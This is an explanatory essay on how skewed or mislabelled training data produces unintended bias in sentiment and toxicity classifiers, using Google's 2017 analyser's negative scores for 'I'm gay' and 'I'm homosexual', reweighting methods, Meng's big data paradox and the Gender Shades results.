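# Sampling bias and unintended bias in machine learning training data, with examples from sentiment analysis

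## Sentiment scores, training data and the meanings of bias

Sentiment analysis is the automatic scoring of texts by how positive or negative an attitude they express, often on a scale from -1 to +1. Companies use it on product reviews and social media posts, and researchers use it on editorials and political speeches. A similar tool, the toxicity classifier, scores how likely a comment is to be rude or abusive, and websites use it to moderate discussions. Developers build both in much the same way: they collect a large number of texts for which they already have the right answers, then use a program to find which features of a text go with which answer.

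A program built like this can pick up a systematic error that nobody intended. The best-known case is Google's 2017 sentiment analyser, which gave negative scores to "I'm gay" and "I'm homosexual". Following a text through an analyser helps explain how such a score can arise without anyone writing a rule for it.

### From text to score

In the textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) demonstrate a tiny sentiment analyser on the four-word film review "predictable with no fun". The model learns from a training set of five short reviews, each with the label "negative" or "positive". The three negative reviews include "no surprises and very few laughs" and a complaint that a film is entirely predictable. The two positive reviews are "very powerful" and "the most fun film of the summer".

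The program first turns the new review into features, which are properties it can count. The simplest scheme, called a bag of words, ignores word order and records only which words occur and how often. The program drops "with" because it isn't in the training set, leaving "predictable", "no" and "fun".

The weight of each of these words comes from the training counts. "Predictable" occurs once among the 14 words of the negative reviews and never among the 9 words of the positive ones. The method adds one to every count, so that a word missing from one class does not get a probability of zero, and adds the vocabulary size of 20 to each total. This gives "predictable" a probability of 2/34 in negative reviews and 1/29 in positive ones, so it is about 1.7 times as likely in a negative review. The figures for "no" are the same. "Fun" has a probability of 1/34 in negative reviews and 2/29 in positive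 ones, so it is about 2.3 times as likely in a positive review.

Three of the five training reviews are negative, so the odds start at 1.5 to 1 for "negative". Multiplying by 1.7 twice and dividing by 2.3 gives odds of about 1.9 to 1. That is a 35% probability that the review is positive, or roughly -0.3 on a scale from -1 to +1. Finally, a threshold, or cut-off, turns the score into a decision. With the threshold at 50%, the output is "negative", which is correct.

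The word with the largest positive weight in this model is "the", because it occurs twice in one positive review and in none of the negative ones. The word with the largest negative weight is "and", which expresses no criticism. With five reviews, this is an accident of the small sample, and a few thousand more would remove it. But the method has no access to what words mean, only to what they appear with, and more data will not remove a pairing that occurs throughout the data.

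Real systems are larger but follow similar steps. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes a method that starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the error on the training set. Its worked example multiplies the number of positive words in a review by 2.5 and the number of negative words by -5.0, adds a few other weighted features, and gets a total of 0.833. The S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^-z), where z is the total, converts this into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. Neural networks learn the features as well as the weights. A developer can also ask a large language model for a label without using a labelled training set.

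Commercial services usually return a score and leave the customer to interpret it. Google Cloud's analyser, according to its documentation, *Natural Language API Basics*, returns a score between -1 and +1 and a separate "magnitude" for the amount of emotion in the text. A score near zero can mean that the text is flat or that its strong feelings cancel out, and the magnitude distinguishes the two cases. The customer chooses the threshold, and might begin by treating anything above 0.25 as clearly positive, then lower the threshold to 0.15 after looking at some results. So the company that acts on the scores is often not the one that trained the model.

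### Populations, samples and two kinds of mistake

No training set contains every relevant text. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) distinguish between the target population (the people or things the developers have in mind), the sample the developers collect, and the use population (the people or things the model is used on). The three do not necessarily match.

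Google's glossary of fairness terms gives the example of a developer who wants to predict how much people will enjoy a film and hands an optional survey to everyone in the front row of a cinema. People in the front row may be keener than those behind them, so they may not represent the whole audience. The audience chose to see the film, so it doesn't represent the wider public. People with strong opinions are also more likely to fill in the survey. The glossary has a separate name for each of these errors and calls only the first "sampling bias". In its broader sense, the term covers all three, because it means any systematic difference between the data collected and the population the model is meant to serve.

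A toxicity classifier produces a false positive when it flags a harmless comment and a false negative when it misses an abusive one. "Positive" here means that the classifier flagged the text, not that the text expresses positive sentiment. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, so a classifier that flags 50 of 1,000 harmless comments has a rate of 5%. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more abuse but also flags more harmless comments, so a website's operators have to decide which mistake is worse. Even when the overall false positive rate looks acceptable, the rate for comments that mention a particular group can be several times higher.

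### Four senses of "bias"

People who argue about biased models often mean different things by "bias". In the statistical sense, bias is error that shifts results in the same direction every time. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the US standards agency NIST, contrasts it with random error, which varies in direction and balances out on average.

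NIST considers this statistical sense of bias too narrow to cover the risks of AI systems. For example, if an analyser scores every text about one group 0.2 too low and every text about another, equally common group 0.2 too high, its average error across all the texts is zero, so it counts as unbiased under the statistical definition.

A second meaning is the preference that a model exists to have. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, point out that every machine learning model "is designed to express a bias". They worked at Jigsaw, a unit of Google that builds toxicity classifiers, and a toxicity classifier ought to give toxic comments higher scores than harmless ones. Take that bias away and nothing useful remains. (The "bias term" in a textbook formula is something else again: a constant that the model adds to its weighted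 sum.)

A model shows unintended bias when it behaves differently for different groups, or for the words that name them, in ways its task does not call for. Words that name groups, such as "gay", "straight", "Muslim" and "deaf", are called identity terms. A common test for this bias is to change the group in a sentence and keep the rest the same. *BTC-SAM* (2025), which presents a method for generating such tests with language models, includes a pair of sentences about a young student perfecting his calligraphy. The student is a Muslim named Mohammed in one sentence and is Jewish and named David in the other. A sentiment analyser should give both sentences the same score.

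Modern models still fail tests of this kind, some much more than others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four large language models as hate speech classifiers, changing only the identity term in a set of hateful sentence templates. The classification changed in 10.5% of the templates for Hy4 and in 0.9% for MiniMax, low enough that MiniMax's true rate could be zero. Overall, all four models' classifications agreed strongly with the correct answers.

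Dixon and colleagues start from the idea that a biased model performs better for some demographic groups than for others. They narrow this to comments *about* some groups, and then to comments that contain particular identity terms, because a website rarely knows the demographics of the people who write on it but can always search for words. This narrower definition misses some unintended bias. *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, an older study of hotel and restaurant reviews, found that sentiment models were more accurate on reviews by women than on reviews by men. A company relying on those models would measure women's opinions more accurately than men's, and checking comments for identity terms would not reveal the difference.

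The last meaning is unfair treatment of people, which Dixon and colleagues distinguish from unintended bias. Their example is a classifier that scores comments containing the word "gay" above the threshold whether or not they are toxic. If a website deletes every comment above the threshold, it treats people unfairly by making it harder for them to discuss subjects where the word naturally comes up. If moderators instead check every comment before publication and use the same model's scores to decide which to read first, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner, which is unfair to everyone else. If the moderators use the model this way but publish the whole batch at once, perhaps nobody is treated unfairly.

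This useful distinction explains why Dixon and colleagues set out to measure and reduce unintended bias. A developer who cannot foresee every use of a model can still improve it for most of them. However, the distinction places much of the emphasis on what happens after the model produces a score. Suresh and Guttag borrow a division between allocative harm, where people lose an opportunity or a resource, and representational harm, where a system stigmatises or stereotypes them. The deleted comment is a fairly good example of allocative harm. A service that returns a negative score for "I'm gay" arguably does representational harm as soon as someone sees the score, before any website acts on it.

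### Where the error gets in

Knowing that a model is biased is not enough to fix it, because the fix depends on the cause. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues at a hospital. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves because the original data had too few women. The other builds a model to pick out good job candidates, using ratings by human assessors as labels, and finds that it rates women lower. He adds more women's CVs, but nothing changes because the labels reflect the assessors' prejudice, including those on the new CVs.

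They express this as a chain of functions. A sampling function *s* draws the sample from the population, and a measuring function *t* turns what the developer cares about, such as whether a person is a good candidate, into a label that can be recorded, such as what the assessor wrote. Collecting more data changes *s* but not *t*, so any fault in *t* also affects the new data.

Historical bias occurs when data is sampled and measured properly but the world it describes is itself biased. Jurafsky and Martin recount a 2018 test of 200 sentiment systems on pairs of sentences that differed only in a first name. Most systems gave lower sentiment scores to sentences with names common among African Americans, such as Shaniqua, than to sentences with names like Stephanie. If the systems' training texts tended to use such names alongside more negative language, the scores may have accurately reflected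 a real prejudice.

Representation bias means that the sample contains too little of some part of the population. An analyser trained on American hotel reviews will have had few examples of teenagers using "sick" as praise. Random sampling does not fully solve the problem. Suresh and Guttag (2019) observe in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, the earlier version of their paper, that a group that makes up 5% of the population makes up about 5% of a perfect sample, so the model still has less data about that group to learn from.

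Measurement bias comes from features and labels that are proxies for something else. Developers often use star ratings as labels for sentiment. Suppose reviewers in one country give five stars to anything satisfactory, while reviewers in another reserve five stars for perfection. The same praise then gets a lower label in the second country, and the model learns to score the way people there write as less positive. Random errors in the ratings would do much less damage, since they cancel out with enough data. Suresh and Guttag also count the prejudices of annotators, the people paid to label texts, as measurement bias.

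Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups who use the same words differently. Suresh and Guttag's example is a study of Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which the researchers hired people from the community to interpret the posts. Some phrases that might convey aggression elsewhere turned out to be lyrics by a local rapper. A general-purpose analyser would have misclassified them however many tweets it had trained on, because the hostile reading may well be correct across Twitter as a whole.

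Evaluation bias is a fault in the test that lets other faults go unnoticed. For example, people rarely state their religion or sexuality in film reviews, so an analyser tested only on film reviews could get every such sentence wrong with almost no effect on its measured accuracy.

The 2021 paper lists two further sources of bias that lie outside the data. Learning bias arises when a training choice, such as compressing the model to save memory, widens an existing gap between groups. Deployment bias arises when people use a model for something other than its intended purpose, and is similar to what Dixon and colleagues call an unfair application.

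Training data can introduce unintended bias into a model in two ways. One is through who and what the data includes, such as whose reviews, which forums and which dialects, and the other is through how words and labels are paired within it. The two overlap, as Suresh and Guttag acknowledge their own categories do. If "gay" appears mostly in abusive comments, the data can be described as lacking harmless uses of the word or as pairing the word with the wrong label. But biased pairings can also occur without a sampling problem. If most people who write "gay" on a forum mean it as an insult, even a perfectly random sample of the forum's comments would teach a classifier to treat the word as a sign of abuse, and drawing the sample again more carefully would not change that.

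## Google's 2017 sentiment analyser and the words "gay" and "homosexual"

On 20 July 2016, Google released a public test version of its Cloud Natural Language API, a service that analyses text sent over the internet by other companies' programs. Google product managers Saxena and Aharon (2016) suggested in *Introducing Cloud Natural Language API, Speech API open beta* that marketers could use it on product reviews and service centres on transcribed phone calls. The British online retailer Ocado, an early customer, called it a viable alternative to a model it had built itself. According to Google Cloud's *Natural Language release notes*, the test phase ended on 15 November 2016 and the sentiment analysis was updated on 4 August 2017. The analyser was already a finished commercial product when it made the news in October 2017.

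### The sentences and their scores

Andrew Thompson was using Google's API for another project when some of its scores began to look wrong. Thompson then typed in simple sentences about religion and reported the results in Motherboard (2017), Vice's technology site. "I'm Christian" got a positive score and "I'm a Sikh" a higher one, but "I'm a Jew" came out slightly negative. Statements about being homosexual and about being a gay black woman were also negative, while a statement about being a dog was neutral.

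Anyone could try the analyser on a Google web page, and other outlets soon did. Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) gives scores of 0 for "I'm straight", -0.2 for "I'm gay" and -0.4 for "I'm homosexual". PinkNews' *Google’s new artificial intelligence bot thinks gay people are bad* (2017) and Mashable's *Google's AI has some seriously messed up opinions about homosexuality* (2017) give slightly different figures.

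| Text | Engadget | PinkNews | Mashable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm straight" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "I'm gay" | -0.2 | – | – |
| "I'm homosexual" | -0.4 | -0.4 | – |
| "I'm a homosexual" | – | – | -0.5 |
| "I'm queer" | – | – | -0.1 |
| "gay people" | – | -0.2 | – |
| "gay men", "gay women", "gay bar", "gay club" | – | -0.1 each | – |
| "I'm a jew" | – | – | -0.1, later -0.2 |
| "I'm black" | – | – | -0.1, later 0.0 |
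| "White power" | – | – | 0.0 |

The disagreement over "I'm straight" matters little, because Google Cloud gives 0.1 as a sample score for a neutral text. The extra "a" may explain why Mashable got -0.5 and the others got -0.4. Timing may also have played a part, since Mashable noticed that some scores changed shortly after Thompson's report appeared. "I'm black" rose to neutral, but "I'm a jew" fell further, which was the wrong direction if Google was already making corrections.

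None of these texts scored as low as -0.6, Google Cloud's sample value for a clearly negative document. Whether a customer would have noticed the error depends on the score below which it treated text as negative. With a cut-off of -0.25, "I'm homosexual" would have counted as negative but "I'm gay" would not. With a cut-off of -0.15, both would have counted.

The published evidence is fewer than twenty short texts, most of which reporters chose because they suspected a problem. That is enough to show that the error existed. "I'm straight" and "I'm gay" differ by one word and neither expresses an attitude, yet the analyser scored them differently. Three outlets independently got negative scores for words naming gay people, and Google accepted that the results were biased.

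The examples reported in 2017 are not enough to show how common the error was. In a sentence as short as "I'm gay", the identity term is almost the only word that can affect the score. In a 200-word hotel review, the other words might outweigh it, or it might change a lukewarm review's score from neutral to negative. Finding out would have required comparing the scores of many ordinary texts that mention gay people with and without the identity terms. None of the 2017 reports describes such a test.

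The analyser also made mistakes that had nothing to do with minorities. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested it in November 2019. It misclassified 7.6% of plainly neutral sentences, such as "That is a private aircraft", and 15% of a set of short sentences with an obvious sentiment, such as "I like this seat". One odd score for a neutral sentence is therefore weak evidence of bias against anyone. The 2017 results are more convincing because every reported phrase containing "gay" or "homosexual" scored negative, including "gay bar" and "gay club", which suggests the words themselves were lowering the scores.

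### Google's apology and the later tests

Google responded on 25 October, the day Thompson's report came out. A spokesperson apologised, said that the company worked hard to avoid bias but did not "always get it right", and promised to "correct this specific case" and to work on more inclusive algorithms generally. Motherboard welcomed the apology in *Google Is Sorry its Sentiment Analyzer is Biased* (2017) but noted that researchers did not yet agree on how best to prevent such biases. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had told Thompson that each individual problem is easy to get around but that "getting around it systematically is very difficult".

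Google Cloud's release notes do not mention a correction, so outsiders have had to infer one from the analyser's scores. Ribeiro and colleagues filled the template "I am a [group] [noun]" with words for nationalities, religions, genders and sexualities, producing sentences such as "I am a black woman". By November 2019, Google's analyser rated all of these sentences neutral, as did Microsoft's and Amazon's, and the results were similar in April 2020. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this does not mean the analysers are fair, only that they are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

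In *Potential Pitfalls With Automatic Sentiment Analysis*, Ungless, Ross and Belle (2023) reported a much larger test, which found what the simple one could not. They combined 30 identity terms with ten templates and a list of emotional words to make 29,472 sentences, then ran them through six sentiment tools, including Google's. One template reads "This [person] told us all about recent wonderful events", where the person might be a lesbian woman, a bisexual two-spirit person or just a person. In a blog post about the study, *TL;DR Queerphobia in Sentiment Analysis* (2023), lead author Eddie Ungless traces the idea to the Vice article.

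Google's analyser gave slightly higher scores to sentences about queer people than to sentences about everyone else, averaging -0.218 against -0.246, although Ungless and colleagues had expected the opposite. Only the gap matters here, since the averages depend on which emotional words are in the sentences. Within the queer group, however, sentences about women scored lower than sentences about men, averaging -0.250 against -0.201. This gap remained when the researchers compared matching identities, such as "bisexual woman" with "bisexual man".

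Adding common terms such as "straight", "gay", "queer" and "asexual" to a sentence did not change its score at all. A model that learns its weights from text is unlikely to arrive at exactly zero for several words. Ungless and colleagues suspect that Google gave the system a list of words to ignore. Less common terms, such as "demisexual", still changed the score. "Same gender loving", a term used by some Black people, raised it, probably because of the word "loving". If there is such a list, Google kept its promise to correct the specific case, but people who use rarer words for themselves benefited less.

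None of these tests covers the new version of the API that Google released in preview in August 2023, which bases sentiment analysis on its large language model PaLM. The nearest evidence comes from the API's separate moderation function, a toxicity classifier. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested it in 2024 on a partly machine-written set of statements about different groups. The classifier flagged 385 of the 400 statements about Jewish people. Since 200 of the 400 were harmless, it must have wrongly flagged at least 185, a false positive rate of over 92%. This suggests that Google had not solved the general problem across the product, although it does not show how the new sentiment model would score "I'm a Jew", because the two functions do different jobs.

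### What might have caused the scores

Google declined to tell Thompson how it had trained the analyser. In its apology, it conceded that the results were biased but did not mention training data. Earlier that year, John Giannandrea, then Google's head of artificial intelligence, had told a conference that "if we give these systems biased data, they will be biased", but he was talking about machine learning in general. Journalists mostly blamed the data, usually qualifying the claim with "likely" or "it looks like". Their explanation is plausible, but nobody outside Google has been able to check it.

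In Thompson's account, a model first learns positive and negative values for words from labelled texts, such as film or restaurant reviews, and then extends these values to other words by association. Thompson's example is "translucent", which would get a positive value if it often appeared in sentences with "good". "Gay" could acquire a negative value in the same way without appearing in a single labelled review. Thompson presents this as how such systems generally work, not as a description of Google's.

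An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that something like this can happen. They tested a research model that had learned sentiment from film reviews, and it always rated "I am a [group] [noun]" sentences negative when the group was black, atheist, gay or lesbian. It rated them positive when the group was Asian or straight. Nobody had given it labels for groups of people. However, the model had seen only positive and negative labels, so it was bad at recognising neutral text of any kind and tended to turn a slight leaning into a positive or negative rating, whereas Google's analyser could return a neutral score and often did.

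Other causes would have produced the same numbers. The people who labelled Google's training texts may have marked sentences about gay people as negative. The training set may have contained so few neutral uses of "homosexual" that a few hostile texts determined its weight, much as one short review made "the" the most positive word in the textbook example. The slightly positive score for "I'm straight" may also have little to do with sexuality. Ungless and colleagues found "straight" listed as a positive word in two sentiment dictionaries, VADER and AFINN, perhaps because of phrases like "a straight answer".

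For "I'm a Jew", Thompson suggests a more specific explanation, which is that hate sites tended to write "Jew", while news sites and other sources were more likely to write "Jewish". This is based on an earlier controversy about Google's search engine, when an antisemitic site called Jew Watch was the top result for "Jew". Google gave a similar explanation at the time, quoted in The Independent, that "the word 'Jew' is often used in an anti-Semitic context".

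If the analyser learned from web pages with the same pattern, it could well have learned to treat "Jew" as negative. But a search ranking is poor evidence of how people use a word. In a magazine story carried by JTA, a Jewish news agency, a Google official said the ranking could be the result of a "Google bomb", an organised effort to push a site to the top. Comparing the scores for "I'm a Jew" and "I'm Jewish" would have tested Thompson's idea, but none of the reports mentions a score for the second sentence. The results do count against a purely grammatical explanation, in which calling oneself "a" something lowers the score, because "I'm a Sikh" scored higher than "I'm Christian".

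### Error or faithful reflection?

Some people thought Google had nothing to apologise for. In the comments under Slashdot's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017), one reader argued that if people use "gay" and "Jew" as insults, an accurate analyser should reflect this, and that correcting the scores would introduce a bias instead of removing one. The reader also asked whether a corrected analyser would fail to detect the antisemitism in *Mein Kampf*.

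The claim about usage is at least partly true. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) examined *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2015, using a program that places words close together if they appear in similar contexts. In 2015, the words closest to "gay" included "couples", "marriage" and "equality", while those closest to "homosexual" included "bestiality", "adultery" and "abhorrent". If a respectable newspaper used the two words so differently, it is not surprising that Google's analyser gave "homosexual" the lower score.

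But negative words near "gay" do not necessarily express a negative attitude to gay people. The same study gives the example "A violently attacked B". Its words are strongly negative, but the writer probably disapproves of A and sympathises with B. In 1986, the words closest to "gay" in the *Times* included "homophobia" and "vigilante". Such words would appear near "gay" both in articles condemning violence against gay people and in articles attacking gay people. An analyser that learns only from which words appear together cannot distinguish between these articles, so its score would be unreliable even as a measure of public opinion.

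IBM's analyser scored the two words in the opposite order to Google's in 2017. In tests by Ungless and colleagues, it gave sentences with "gay" an average of -0.502 and sentences with "homosexual" an average of -0.406. The comparison is rough because the sentences and years were different, but it suggests that the scores depend on each company's data and methods as well as on how people use the words.

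The main problem with the objection is that Google Cloud describes sentiment analysis as determining "a writer's attitude as positive, negative, or neutral", not as surveying how people use words. Someone who writes "I'm gay" may be proud, worried or just answering a question, but the sentence itself expresses neither pride nor worry. A reply on Slashdot argued that once you know the context, how other people use the word elsewhere should make no difference, and that a lookup table is enough if you only want the average usage of each word.

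An analyser can detect the hostility in *Mein Kampf* from its claims about Jews. If the analyser instead lowers the score whenever the word "Jew" appears, it will give the book a low score, but it will also lower the scores of a speech in memory of the Holocaust's victims and a man's cheerful account of his Jewish family.

The score may be better understood as a prediction based on other texts. If most of the training texts containing "I'm gay" were unhappy, perhaps because their writers were describing rejection or bullying, then a slightly negative score is a reasonable guess about a text that contains nothing else, and the learning method may have worked as designed. But a customer analysing hotel reviews wants to know what each guest thought of the hotel. When a guest mentions being gay and praises the breakfast, a prediction based on other people's unhappiness makes the score less accurate.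 The same association would be a finding for a historian studying how newspapers write about gay people, but it is an error in a tool meant to measure the writer's attitude.

The objectors have a stronger case about the remedy. If Google did make its analyser ignore words like "gay" and "queer", it also removed useful context. Ungless and colleagues give the example of "sickening", which is high praise among some queer people, particularly Black and Latinx ones, and usually an insult elsewhere. An analyser that ignores words that indicate a writer's community is less likely to distinguish the compliment from the insult.

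## How an unrepresentative sample misleads a model

Nobody outside Google can say how much a skewed sample contributed to the 2017 scores. Statisticians know much more about how skewed samples affect models in general, and understanding the main results takes only basic probability.

### Selection by text and selection by label

Imagine every text that an analyser will ever have to score, each with its correct label. Call the text x and the label y, so that P(x, y) is how common each combination is. Let S = 1 if a text ends up in the training set and S = 0 if it does not. The developer wants the model to learn P(x, y), but every text in the training set has S = 1. The model therefore learns P(x, y | S = 1), which is how common each combination is among the collected texts. A short formula connects the two:

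P(x, y | S = 1) = P(x, y) × P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1)

The fraction at the end is the chance of collecting this kind of text with this label, divided by the chance of collecting texts in general. The sample is representative if this fraction equals 1 for every kind of text. If it equals 2 for rave reviews, the training set contains twice as many of them as a representative sample would.

Some kinds of sampling bias do more damage than others. Suppose a developer collects only hotel reviews longer than 100 words. Selection then depends only on a review's text, so reviews with the same text are equally likely to be included whatever their labels. The model is trained on no short reviews and may score them inaccurately, but the long reviews have the same mix of labels in the sample as outside it. In symbols, P(y | x, S = 1) = P(y | x), where x is the text, y is the label, and S = 1 means the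 review was included.

Now suppose that unhappy guests are more likely to post reviews. Of 1,000 guests who would sum up their stay as "The room was small", 600 enjoyed the stay and 400 did not. If 10% of the happy guests and 40% of the unhappy ones post a review, the developer collects 60 positive and 160 negative examples of the same sentence. The model learns that "The room was small" is negative 73% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Whether a review is collected depends on its label as well as its text, and the developer cannot tell from the 220 collected reviews that 540 happy guests did not post.

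### How collections of text become skewed

Real reviews show signs of this kind of selection. Srirag, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English*, collected Google reviews of places in Australia, India and the United Kingdom and added a set from New York City. Five-star reviews made up between 49% and 61% of each group, and three-star reviews between 5% and 10%. Perhaps most people love the places they visit. It is also likely that people with mild opinions seldom write reviews, and the reviews alone cannot show which explanation is right.

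Data can also leave out people who never get the chance to post. Suresh and Guttag give the example of smartphone app data, which underrepresents older and poorer people because fewer of them own smartphones. They add that data can become unrepresentative over time, even if it was collected without mistakes. This matters a great deal for data that contains slang.

The developer's decisions add to the skew, often for good reasons. Srirag and colleagues included Australian cities with at least 10,000 residents but only Indian cities with at least 100,000. They left out tourist attractions to avoid mistaking visitors for locals, and dropped reviews that a program did not recognise as English. Such a filter probably removes some Indian reviews that mix English with another language, as is normal in India. Location was also a rough guide to how people write. Two of the researchers, one a native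 speaker of British English and the other of Indian English, tried to tell from the text alone where reviews came from. Their agreement was 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

When developers need more text than one website can offer, they use a crawler, a program that finds pages by following links. It collects a lot of text from public sites that many pages link to, and little or none from private groups and chat apps. A crawler will find many news reports about gay people, but far fewer messages in which a man mentions his boyfriend while arranging dinner.

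Searching by keyword can distort a sample even more. Abusive comments are rare, so someone building a toxicity classifier may search for insults instead of labelling comments at random. Suppose 10,000 comments on a forum contain the word "gay" and 500 of them are abusive. Half of the abusive comments and 1% of the harmless ones also contain an insult on the developer's list. The search returns 250 abusive comments and 95 harmless ones, so the share of abuse among comments with "gay" rises from 5% to 72%. Selection depended only on the text, so a model that took every word into account could still learn the right labels. But a model that gives each word a fixed weight is likely to mislabel comments, especially if the developer adds harmless comments on other subjects to the training set.

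### Correcting a sample with weights

A developer who knows how the selection worked can partly undo it by giving each collected text an importance weight:

w(x) = P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x)

During training, the program multiplies the model's error on each text by that text's weight. Suppose half of all reviews are long, and the developer collects 3% of the long ones and 1% of the short ones. Each review's weight is the overall collection rate, 2%, divided by the rate for its length, so a long review gets a weight of 2/3 and a short one a weight of 2. The sample contains three long reviews for every short one, but those three have a combined weight of 2, the same as the short one. Long and short reviews therefore count equally in training, which matches their equal shares of all reviews.

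The method requires every kind of text to have some chance of being collected, because weights cannot replace missing texts. Given the text, selection must also be independent of the label. When both conditions hold, P(S = 1 | x, y) equals P(S = 1 | x), and multiplying by w(x) cancels the fraction in the selection formula, leaving P(x, y). The reviews of small rooms violate the second condition. All 220 have the same text and therefore the same weight, so 73% of them remain negative whatever the weight.

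Researchers can meet both conditions when they control the selection themselves. In active learning, a program picks which texts people should label next. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) describes a version in which the program picks texts at random, using probabilities it sets itself, so it has exactly the right weights. The drawback is extra variance, meaning the results differ more from one sample to the next.

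Most developers have to estimate the weights. *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Vogel, Achab and colleagues, 2020) calls it "unrealistic" to assume that the true weights are known, but shows that some outside information about the population is often enough to estimate them. Estimates introduce errors, and *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) analyses how these affect the accuracy of the finished model. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) warns that errors can become very large when the selection is strong. If a developer collects one text in 100 overall but only one in 10,000 from people over 80, each text from someone over 80 gets a weight of 100, and a single sarcastic review can distort what the model learns about the whole age group.

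### One word with two meanings

A model can serve a minority badly even when its training sample is perfectly representative. Suppose group A uses "sick" to mean "bad" (correct label -1), while group B uses it as praise (correct label +1). A simple analyser must give the word a single score. Least squares picks the score with the smallest average squared error on the training set, which is the average of the labels.

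If 95% of the training examples come from A, the score is 0.95 × (-1) + 0.05 × (+1) = -0.9. But if the analyser's users will be 70% A and 30% B, a representative sample would give 0.70 × (-1) + 0.30 × (+1) = -0.4. Below are the squared errors for these users, with an evenly split sample for comparison.

| Training sample | Score for "sick" | Squared error for A | Squared error for B | Average over all users |
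|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% A, 5% B | -0.9 | 0.01 | 3.61 | 1.09 |
| 70% A, 30% B | -0.4 | 0.36 | 1.96 | 0.84 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Representative sampling lowers the average error from 1.09 to 0.84, the lowest possible with a single score. However, the analyser still scores group B's praise as mild criticism, and it has become less accurate for group A. Collecting equal numbers from both groups treats them equally but makes the word's score useless for both.

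Weighting the texts can correct the score only if the developer recorded which group each text came from. A weight of about 0.74 for A and 6 for B would then bring the score to -0.4, the same as in a representative sample. Without that record, every use of "sick" gets the same weight and the score stays at -0.9.

A model that can tell the two uses of "sick" apart would help B. The surrounding words often make this possible, since few people would misread "that trick was sick" or "the oysters made me sick". But a model has to learn these clues from examples. In a training set with 1,000 uses of "sick", only 50 would come from B, and perhaps a handful of those would be about skateboarding. Suresh and Guttag also mention methods that learn a partly separate function for each group. They point out that making a model ignore group membership does not solve the problem, which is a reason to doubt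 that Google's apparent list of words to ignore could have been a complete solution.

### Why a larger sample may not help

It is tempting to think that an enormous dataset makes up for a skewed one. In 2018 the statistician Meng, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed how little size can achieve. For any dataset, the average in the sample differs from the average in the population by exactly

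error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the dataset, σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the values vary, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between a value and its presence in the dataset. If high values are more likely to get in, ρ is positive and the sample average is too high. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any method of collecting data, provided the recorded values are correct. Random sampling works because it keeps ρ extremely close to zero.

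Meng estimates a ρ of about -0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump, based on a large survey about the 2016 US election. Even a correlation this small, which most researchers would dismiss, makes a large sample much less useful. Suppose 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, answered a survey with the same ρ. The error would be 0.005 × √99 × σ, or about 0.05σ. A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, which is also 0.05σ when n is 400. So the 2.3 million answers are worth about as much as 400 random ones. If ρ stayed the same, another 2.3 million answers would be worth roughly another 400.

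The usual margin of error makes the problem worse because it shrinks as the dataset grows and doesn't account for ρ. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In this example, the real error is about 75 times the standard error calculated as if the sample were random.

The least-squares score for "sick" is an average of labels, so the formula applies to it. If the developer has collected 1% of all uses of the word, a correlation of -0.055 is enough to move the score from -0.4 to -0.9. This correlation arises when a text by someone in A is about eight times as likely to enter the training set as one by someone in B. Averaging three or four uses of "sick" picked at random would typically be as accurate as averaging millions collected in this way. Collecting ten times as many would not help if the split between A and B remained 95 to 5.

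Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because the sample contains no information about the missing texts. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) applies the formula to a very large COVID-19 survey by comparing the survey with outside benchmark figures. Pollsters can likewise compare a poll with the election result, but no comparable official figures exist for how often people use "sick" as praise.

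*Big data, big problems* (2021), which defends large surveys for purposes such as tracking trends, objects that the formula leaves out every kind of survey error except sampling bias. Text data also has other errors, and wrong labels can do as much harm as missing authors. A skewed sample may also be good enough for some purposes. If a collection of tweets always contains too many young people, its average mood will be wrong, but a sudden drop in that average may still reflect a real change.

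Another reason not to apply the formula too broadly is that it concerns averages, and Meng leaves predictions about individuals to a separate paper. A modern language model can score "sick" differently depending on the context. If it can tell B's usage from the context, it needs only enough examples, and 5% of 100 million texts is five million. More data can then help a minority, but experiments are needed to show how well this works in practice.

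### Gender Shades

The best-known experiment on accuracy gaps between groups used photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. Their test set consisted of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, which gave a fairly even balance of skin tones and genders. These were the error rates in 2017:

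| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

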